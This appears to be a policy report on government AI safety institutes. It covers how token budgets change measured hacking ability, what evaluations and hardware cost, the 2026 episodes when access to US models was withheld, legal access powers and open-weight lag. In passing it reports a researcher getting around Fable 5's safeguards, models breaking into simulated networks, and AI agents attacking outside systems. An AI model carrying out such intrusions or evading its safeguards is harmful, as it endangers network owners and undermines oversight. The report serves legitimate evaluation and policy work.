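| 50 million | 30% |
| 100 million | 35% |
| 200 million | 41% |

The first 5-point gain takes 2 million tokens, while the gain from 30 to 35 per cent takes 50 million. The curve must also flatten eventually, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

AISI reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, on the stricter 80 per cent measure. The invented break-in took a person four hours. If the same figures applied to it, an evaluator with the small budget would report that the best models usually couldn't be relied on to do it, while one testing the same models on the same network with the large budget would report that they could.

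### Why cheap tests mislead

A fixed token limit hinders agents most on the longest tasks, which tend to need the most tokens and are also the ones that worry governments most. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

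A low token limit could have given a badly misleading result on Zero Energy, the hardened network that two OpenAI models broke into. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. With a limit of 50 million, at least half of its successes would have counted as failures. With a limit of 2.5 million, it would probably have failed every time, and a minister might have heard that the network was safe.

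Low token limits can also hide how fast models are improving, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in the length of hacking tasks was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a doubling time of four months at the lower limit would be two and a half months at the higher one. An expert who tests only at low limits may therefore underestimate how quickly her knowledge is going out of date.

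AISI wants evaluators to publish the whole curve instead of a single score. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes the same and would extend it to the frameworks companies use to judge whether a model is dangerous.

This evidence has limits. In the hacking tests, the software signaled when a model had succeeded. An intruder can often tell that anyway, but people in other fields may not know whether an answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models got feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they didn't. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, and the gains on them differed widely between models.

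A very large budget can also be wasteful. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high for small budgets because very short runs rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget that minimizes it is sensible for an evaluator who wants to know what an attack would cost a criminal, but finding the most a model can do takes a larger one.

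### The price of a test campaign

The runs themselves are cheap. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for the slower GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run cost an estimated $50, and that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November. At the median price, that model's 12 runs would have cost about $2,000.

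Suppose an institute wants ten runs on each of five networks as hard as Zero Energy. At the median costs, the 50 runs would total $8,400 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $21,450 with GPT-6 Astra. The actual bill could be higher, because a few very long runs can raise the average well above the median and failed runs cost money too.

The institute also has to build the networks. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. If four people had worked on it full time, at $150,000 a year each including overheads, their time would have cost $250,000, or about 125 times as much as the 12 runs. Five such networks would cost $1.25 million. The team size and pay are assumptions, but even a team a tenth of that size would have cost more than the runs.

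An institute can spread the cost of a network over many models, though perhaps not for long if the models keep solving it on the first attempt. It can also buy a network from a company such as SpecterOps, whose *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios that the company hosts and can run in large numbers at once. But evaluators who buy a network get less practice designing one, and AISI's experience suggests that much of the difficulty is in the design.

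The runs may not stay cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $2.30 per million tokens. AISI thinks a week-long task may need a billion tokens, which would cost $2,300 per run at that price, or $115,000 for 50 runs. Falling prices could offset some of the increase. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

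Evaluators can also use less compute. AISI has released optstop, a program that it says continues a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens, while the full evaluation, with five runs on each of 107 tasks, can use nearly 27 billion. But the study found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would be able to do, which is usually what a government wants to know.

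### Hardware for work inside a model

An institute that wants to read a model's activations has to hold the whole model in its chips' memory. If an open-weight model has 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual weights) and each takes up one byte, the weights fill 1,050 gigabytes. A common type of server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in all, so the model doesn't fit.

Two such servers have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 230 for the activations and the text the model is working on. Other choices change the number of chips considerably.

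| What the institute does | Bytes per parameter | Memory needed | 80-gigabyte chips, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a compressed copy | 0.5 | 525 gigabytes | 7 |
| Runs the model at one byte | 1 | 1,050 gigabytes | 14 |
| Runs it at higher precision | 2 | 2,100 gigabytes | 27 |
| Trains all the weights by a standard method | 16 | 16,800 gigabytes | 210 |

The compressed copy fits on one server, but compression changes the numbers the researchers want to study. Training needs much more memory because the computer also has to store several other numbers for every weight, including how to adjust it and a record of recent adjustments. Some methods train a small addition to the model and leave the original weights unchanged, which brings the memory needed much closer to what running the model requires. Newer chips also have more memory. Eight 141-gigabyte chips have 1,128 gigabytes in total,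 just enough for the model at one byte per weight.

If a chip rents for $3 an hour, two servers cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a month of continuous use. Training all the weights would take 27 servers, which would cost $648 an hour, or about $109,000 a week. These figures assume that the chips are available and that the institute has engineers who can keep 216 chips working together.

This money lets the institute study a model without a developer being able to see its questions, withdraw the model or change it halfway through, as one could with an API. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work depends on having a model's weights. Still, much of this research doesn't need a giant model. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and runs on a good desktop computer.

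### What an institute can afford

If CAISI's thirty or so staff cost $200,000 each a year with overheads, its annual payroll is about $6 million. Running a full set of 107 hacking puzzles five times each would cost about $5,350, at the average of $10 a run that AISI reported for a limit of 50 million tokens. Repeating that for forty evaluations, about as many as CAISI had completed by May 2026, would cost $214,000, less than 4 per cent of the annual payroll.

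By contrast, renting the 216 chips for a year would cost $5.7 million, nearly as much as the staff. So even a small institute can probably afford the compute for long tests of this kind, but it could easily lack the money to run large experiments of its own.

AISI can also pay outsiders to do research. Its Alignment Project funds work on making AI systems behave as intended. According to AISI, it chose 60 projects in February 2026, when new partners brought its total funding to £27 million. Such grants increase the number of experts a government can consult, but the researchers' experience stays with them when the grants end.

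### Who pays for the runs

A developer can offer an institute free use of its model, often as credits. The published price of a run, such as $168, is an estimate of what the model usage was worth, and the institute may have paid all, some or none of it.

Free credits alone probably don't make an institute dependent on a developer. If the developer withdrew $5,350 in credits, the institute could pay that amount itself. It depends on the developer far more for the unreleased model and the version without safeguards, which it can't buy elsewhere.

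A more realistic danger is that the developer limits how many tokens the testers may use. A smaller budget tends to produce a lower score, and a developer that wants to release its model may prefer a lower score for dangerous abilities. Even without bad intentions, a company short of chips might allow the testers fewer runs in the busy week before a launch. Paying the full price wouldn't solve this, because an unreleased model runs only where its developer permits.

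An institute could protect itself by agreeing with the company on a minimum number of tokens before testing starts, then publishing the number it used. Readers could then tell whether a low score came from the model or from the token budget. The risk from credits is greater for a university group or small institute that couldn't otherwise afford the tests, since it might have to give up a line of work if the company withdrew the credits over its findings.

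### Is compute really a precondition?

A team with access to new models but very little compute can still learn a lot. If a model breaks into a payroll server on a budget of $5, no bigger test is needed to show that it can. A failure on that budget is much less informative, because the model might succeed with more compute. Teams therefore often don't need much compute to find a dangerous ability, but they do need it to rule one out with any confidence.

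Some important work also depends more on skill than on tokens. When CAISI found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, its staff had to work out how to turn apparently harmless weaknesses into an attack, which they might never have learned from more runs of a standard test.

Countries with small budgets can share the work. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests on two open-source models, while Kenya, Canada and South Korea joined in the analysis. This way, people can learn to interpret a model's logs without paying for any runs. But the baseline tests were limited to 2.5 million tokens, so participants may have learned from runs that ended too soon.

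A team with plenty of compute but no unreleased models could have discovered most of what AISI found about budgets. Of the 12 models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, all but Claude Mythos Preview were on general sale. AISI may have used versions with weaker filters for the hacking tests, but the results in mathematics and software didn't depend on them.

Other researchers have done similar work with public products. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four commercial coding agents 100 million tokens per attempt, with five attempts at each of 14 problems. That comes to 28 billion tokens, slightly more than the full 107-task evaluation of a single model. The researchers say they chose 14 problems because of their compute budget, so they had to test fewer problems to allow long runs.

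*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measured how well models attack and defend computer systems at different levels of spending, mostly through developers' public APIs. Success at attacking rose steadily as the budget grew, but Claude Fable 5 refused the attacking tasks, so the researchers could report only how well it defended. A larger budget wouldn't have let them measure how well it could attack, because they needed Anthropic to supply a version that didn't refuse.

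## When access was withheld in 2026, and what law can compel

A government that can pay for long tests still needs someone to give it access to the model. On three occasions between June and October 2026, Anthropic or the US government withheld new American models from foreigners who expected to use or test them. These episodes are a kind of natural experiment on whether experts lose competence without access, because the decisions to withhold the models had nothing to do with the experts' skill.

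### The export order of June

AISI started from a strong position. It was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos in April, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic designed Fable 5 for the public and lifted some safeguards for Mythos 5.

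*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the order to an Amazon researcher who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the administration about the method, and officials feared that criminals could use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method also worked on models that had been on the market for months.

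Anthropic then suspended both models for all its customers, because it was hard to suspend them only for foreigners, as the order required. American evaluators, whom the order didn't cover, may have lost access too, unless they had a separate arrangement.

Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented. More than 100 American companies and institutions could use Mythos 5 again, according to a Reuters story in ARY News, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it without an export licence, but companies not on the approved list still needed one. The same day OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners and had shared their details with the authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".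 A lawyer at a free speech group complained that nobody knew how officials had chosen the companies. Whoever controls such a list also decides which outside experts can practise on a new model first.

The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Fable 5 returned the next day with extra filters. The public had been without it for 19 days.

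The order's wording covered AISI's British staff, though it is unclear whether they were using either model at the time. If they lost access, they had regained it by July, when AISI ran Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on its simulated networks.

Other institutes were more shaken. In *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026), Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, described a meeting in Seoul where delegates wanted Washington to share relevant information before it took a similar step again. This was a modest request, since a warning would help an institute finish its tests but wouldn't let it keep the model.

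### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, and AISI wasn't among them. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, said this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations.

Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* gives a fuller account of the same Financial Times report. A British government source said that national security officials were worried and feared a new trend in which AISI no longer got the most advanced models. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment, but it had said the week before that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.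 In August, the Cabinet Office had reportedly ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access would mean.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a calmer account in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He acknowledged that AISI didn't have Anthropic's latest model, according to Mint, citing Politico. But he said AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He said AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models" that mark big advances across the industry.

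He was probably replying to the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee. Its chair had written to him on 7 September to complain that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Byrne's letter didn't mention Mythos.

De Zoete's letter and the press reports give the same facts but differ on how worrying they are, and each side had reasons for its tone. A director whose institute depends on developers' goodwill has little to gain from criticising one of them in front of MPs, while officials who brief a newspaper anonymously may want ministers to take a harder line. De Zoete's claim is also limited, because AISI can test "a range of models" that represent big jumps in capability and still miss an important one.

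The reports also differ on whether Anthropic explained the restriction. Mint quoted the company as saying that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard, reported that Anthropic gave no explanation. Both could be right, because the company's statement describes the restriction but gives no reason for it.

A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American authorities had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. None of these accounts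 dates the request, so it is unclear whether the request explains the decision about Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier.

A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure US systems before sharing them with partners. This reason has some force, because a model that is good at breaking into networks is dangerous if it leaks, and each additional group of testers is another place it could leak from. But if AISI tests a model through an API, the weights stay with the company. Britain also has networks to protect, and its defenders lose time while they wait.

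The official added that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with events in April, when AISI had published its findings on Mythos weeks before the US agency that defends critical infrastructure could use the model. The claim fits GPT-6 Astra better, since American officials may have reviewed that model before AISI did.

The British government replied that AI risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone" and that AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies. It didn't publicly object to the request.

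### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Reuters reported that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately comment, in a story published by The Business Times as *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. Bloomberg also described the change as a reversal of US policy in its report on the speech, published by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A British minister has therefore confirmed the reversal, but the US government apparently has not.

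*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the change and that it also covers Google DeepMind's models. Narayan partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought ministers and technology executives together.

When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

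AISI has tested at least one new model since then, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, though it may not have had the model before release. The results it published in December covered only OpenAI's models, so they don't show whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its own.

### Whether anyone lost expertise

No loss of expertise is visible after any of these interruptions, probably because they were too short to cause a detectable one. The table estimates how much the length of tasks that the best models can complete would have grown during each gap, assuming it doubles every four months. It includes the longer wait of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which did not obtain Mythos 5 until September.

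| Interruption | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, suspended for all customers | 19 days | 11% |
| Mythos 5.1, from launch to Narayan's announcement | 41 days | 26% |
| White House request, from Politico's report to Narayan's announcement | 18 days | 11% |
| ENISA's wait for Mythos 5 | About 3 months | 68% |

A tester who misses about a quarter of a doubling still has nearly all her skills. AISI's staff also had GPT-6 Astra to work with throughout September, and published their simulation results on it four days after Politico's story. Testing the argument properly would require a team that had no new models at all for much longer.

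Without access, AISI could tell ministers nothing first-hand in September about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic described as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity. This supports the claim that experts without access to a particular model don't know what it can do, but not the stronger claim that they stop being experts.

The gap is a poor explanation for AISI's failed prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy network, because the models that solved it came from OpenAI, which had given AISI early access to the first of them. AISI's later work does not prove that its skills were intact, either. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted a letter in which AISI said that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global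 action*. AISI could have written much the same letter with knowledge that was three months out of date.

ENISA is a better comparison in principle, because it began testing Mythos 5 much later than AISI. Comparing the two agencies' first reports on the model could show whether ENISA missed things that AISI found, but it would be hard to separate the effects of the delay from those of differences in staff, money and experience.

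A longer exclusion might hurt AISI's recruitment before anyone's skills faded. Researchers who could earn more at an AI company may join AISI partly to work on models that few other people can see. If AISI lost access to those models, some of the researchers would probably leave and take their knowledge with them.

### Who can stop access

Access requires at least three parties to cooperate, and any one of them can end it. The developer can decline to share a model, or withdraw one from more people than a government has told it to, as Anthropic did in June. The developer's home government can forbid sharing by order, as Lutnick did, or discourage it by request.

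A government can also stop its own institute's experts from working with a model. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also set out a six-month plan to phase out the government's use of Anthropic's tools. A broader ban could have ended CAISI's testing agreement with Anthropic, which stayed in place according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

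A government can lose experts as well as access to models. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to direct CAISI. He was out after four days, amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. CAISI probably lost more expertise through his departure than it would have from a few weeks without a model.

Britain's government doesn't appear to have stopped AISI from testing anything. But AISI is part of a government department and no statute protects it, so ministers could shrink it or give it other work.

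A law could help with some of these problems. A right of access binds the developer, and a statute that establishes an institute restrains the institute's own government, but neither binds a foreign government.

### What the EU can demand

The European Union has gone furthest in making access a legal duty. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

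The Commission would normally start with Article 91, which lets it require a developer to supply documents and other information. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also use that article to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The request must give a reason and a deadline. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

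The Commission sent its first information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. In October the commissioner for digital technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that Anthropic and OpenAI had received requests after their agents attacked outside systems. Those requests covered much the same subjects as the August ones and may be the same letters. At that stage the Commission had asked only for information and had found no breach, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, so it had not yet used Article 92.

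ENISA nevertheless has Mythos 5. It was testing the model by 10 September, after Brussels had negotiated with Anthropic, according to an AFP story in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The three months in the title of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) evidently run from the launch of Mythos 5 in June, while TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA* counts five months from the announcement of the first Mythos model in April. ENISA got GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch.

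The negotiations suggest that Anthropic agreed to share the model, and no formal demand under Article 92 has come to light, so TecnoAndroid seems to overstate the case when it presents this access as one of the first practical uses of the AI Act. The new powers may still have helped, because a company that expects a legal demand has a reason to settle early, and both models arrived within six weeks of the powers taking effect. But the United States had also lifted its export order by then, which removed another obstacle.

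The AI Act does little for experts who want to practise on unreleased models, because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing unless a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches even that far. Article 92 could therefore give European evaluators a deeper look at models already on sale, possibly including versions without safeguards, but little or no early warning. Voluntary access gave AISI the Mythos Preview results within a week of the announcement, and the Act probably couldn't have given anyone results that soon.

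### Proposals in Britain and the United States

British critics argued against voluntary access long before AISI lost any access. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that new statutory powers should replace voluntary access. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed turning AISI into a regulator and said the government had already promised to put AISI on a statutory footing.

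The interruptions increased support for the idea in Parliament. On 18 November the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised AISI but warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release", and listed the lack of statutory access powers among ten gaps in British safeguards. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the bill would create a regulator that could pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and make developers submit their safety claims to independent checks. Unlike the EU's rules, these powers would apply while a model was still in development.

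The regulator would be separate from AISI. The Tony Blair Institute has argued for this separation because AISI might lose trust as a technical body if it could also punish the companies it tests. An engineer who can speak frankly to an evaluator today might want a lawyer present if the evaluator could fine her employer. Separation would only partly solve this problem, because developers would still be careful about what they told AISI if it passed its findings to the regulator.

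The opposite worry is that AISI has too little power to be useful. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* points out that AISI can't make companies engage with it and can't act if it finds a serious risk. On this view, trust is less useful than it seems, since a developer can stop cooperating just when its model becomes most worrying.

The government hadn't committed to either position. Narayan told the committee in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The measures reported in October would require companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches, which is separate from access to models. At the end of November, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they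 could decline.

The American debate is partly about whether CAISI should be established in law. In May 2026 it had no permanent legal standing, and Congress hadn't passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. Such a bill would make it harder for an administration to close the center or change its purpose, and might secure its budget. CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV. But developers could still withhold models unless Congress also required them to submit models for testing, which is much more controversial.

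### When the developer's government objects

A legal right of access is easiest to enforce against a company that has staff, customers or assets in the country. The leading American developers sell in Britain, so Parliament could make access a condition of selling there. But the committee concedes that the developers of most of the best models are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction.

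Controlling access to its market also gives Britain little leverage over an unreleased model. A developer that didn't want to share a model with AISI could launch it in Britain a few months late, or not at all. A British law that covered only models on sale in Britain wouldn't have applied to Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use.

A British law would have had its best chance of securing access in the case of the September request, because the White House seems to have asked rather than ordered, though later reports use stronger words. A company with a legal duty to give AISI its models could have told the White House that it had no choice. But the White House might then have replaced the request with an order.

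No British or European law would have helped much against an order like the one in June. Anthropic would have had to break American law to comply with a foreign one, and would almost certainly have obeyed its own government and accepted the fine. Britain or the EU could have responded by banning the company's models, but that would have left their experts with even fewer models to study.

It is less certain that American law supports such an order. Reddie explains that Congress and the Commerce Department designed export controls for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. When a British evaluator uses Mythos over a network, the weights stay in the United States and only the answers leave. Whether this counts as an export is unsettled, and the dispute over Anthropic's models ended without resolving the question.

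Current US law is better suited to stopping developers from sharing models than to making them share. Only the American government can give foreign institutes reliable access to American models, for instance through a treaty that exempts recognised testers from export orders or guarantees them notice. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. Trump has called worldwide regulation of AI a "globalist scheme".

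## How far experts get without early access

Many researchers test AI models only after their release. The strong claim is that experts who can't use the newest models soon stop being experts. If so, these researchers' work should be visibly out of date.

Experts without early access can pay to use a closed model once it is on sale, with the developer's safeguards on. They can also download open-weight models and do almost anything they like with them.

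### Open-weight models are a few months behind

Experts without early access can practice on open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. In July 2026 AISI reported that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at these tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

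AISI's main evidence came from 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suited someone like a data analyst with no real hacking experience, and the hardest required at least ten years in the field. Each model got five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That limit is low enough to hide some of what a model can do, but the models matched the same closed models when AISI used 50 million tokens and a larger set of 96 tasks.

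AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, its 32-step network attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. The headline figure of 4 to 7 months doesn't fit the result for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

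AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about abilities other than hacking. CAISI tested the same two models on more subjects, and its results suggest the warning was sensible.

| Open-weight model | What the test covered | Tester | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | AISI | None; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
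| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five subjects, including hacking | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | All subjects together | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

CAISI gets its overall figures from a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability score *a* and each task a difficulty score *d*, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

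*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400))

In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4-Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task with a difficulty of 800, DeepSeek V4-Pro would succeed half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI expresses the lag in months by looking for an older American model with a similar score.

The gap between two models can vary widely by task. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 97 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's perfect score, but 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a test of translating software between programming languages. An overall lag of eight months therefore doesn't show how far behind an open-weight model is at, say, planning an experiment with a virus.

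For an expert who practises only on open-weight models, a lag of 4 to 7 months is tolerable. On the four-month doubling trend, the best closed models can complete tasks about two to three and a half times as long as those she is used to can. She may set her limits too low and make her tests too easy, but she is not a beginner. The lag grows between open-weight releases, so she is usually somewhat further behind than this. AISI adds that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

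### What CAISI learned by downloading the weights

CAISI downloaded the weights of both Chinese models and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. This way, it didn't have to send its private test questions to a Chinese company, which could have trained its next model on them.

CAISI also used the weights to check DeepSeek's claims. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that its model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on a well-known set of science questions, which suggests that the company reported its scores honestly. But on tests that CAISI had chosen before it saw any results, the model was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's figures could all be correct and still mislead, because DeepSeek chose which tests to report.

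Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42 per cent on the private software test, but the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60 per cent in the DeepSeek evaluation.

CAISI's evaluators had the model's weights but still needed a prompt from its developer, Z.ai, for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Z.ai had published the prompt on the model's public download page, so the evaluators could get it without early access, even though experts without such access might be expected to lose this sort of knowledge, which quickly goes out of date.

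CAISI could have removed GLM-5.2's refusals altogether, but it didn't test such a version. It had little need to, because although GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, it never refused during CAISI's ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks.

The two institutes had less freedom with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, and explain in it that they ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

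These tests show how much a skilled team can learn from open-weight models. They are weaker evidence that a team stays skilled without early access, because both institutes also practise on unreleased models. People outside the institutes are a better comparison on that point.

### Researchers who buy access like anyone else

It isn't always obvious which experts lack early access. Apollo Research, for example, is independent of the AI companies, but Anthropic let it test Claude Sonnet 4.5 early. At least three pieces of work seem to have relied on public models or on models the researchers built themselves.

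*Beyond Success Rate* relied mostly on public APIs but reached much the same conclusion about bigger budgets and hacking as AISI did with far better access. It included models as recent as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only that June.

Zhong and colleagues used small models of their own to show that several popular tools for looking inside a model don't reliably help testers. That result would help an institute decide what to ask a developer for. Some of the researchers may see unreleased models in other work, but they didn't need any for this experiment.

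Arena, a platform that ranks models, reported within days of Kimi K3's release that the model beat even the best American models at some tasks, such as building the visible part of a website, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Kimi K3 was well behind them at hacking, so Arena's result is further evidence that the lag varies between abilities. This is a less clear example of work done without early access than the others, because Arena sometimes tests models for developers before release and may have had Kimi K3 early.

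None of this work looks out of date, which counts against the strong claim, at least if "the newest models" means unreleased ones. Experts may still need to practise on some fairly recent model, as all of these people did. Three examples also can't show how common good work is, because outsiders whose skills have lapsed may publish nothing, or publish work that nobody notices.

Outsiders who pay for their own access also have more freedom to criticise. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit their evaluation firms' access or stop using those firms. A company would find it harder to silence a researcher who uses the same product as millions of customers, though it could still close her account.

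### What developers' own reports add

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. The card may be an outside expert's only detailed account of a version she can't use. It may also describe the work of testers who had early access, as OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra described AISI's work.

After a model is released, outsiders can check some of the claims in its system card, such as how often the public version refuses dangerous requests. They can't check the results for a version without safeguards because they don't have access to it. They also rarely have the full logs, which showed the stray file and the refusals in the invented break-in.

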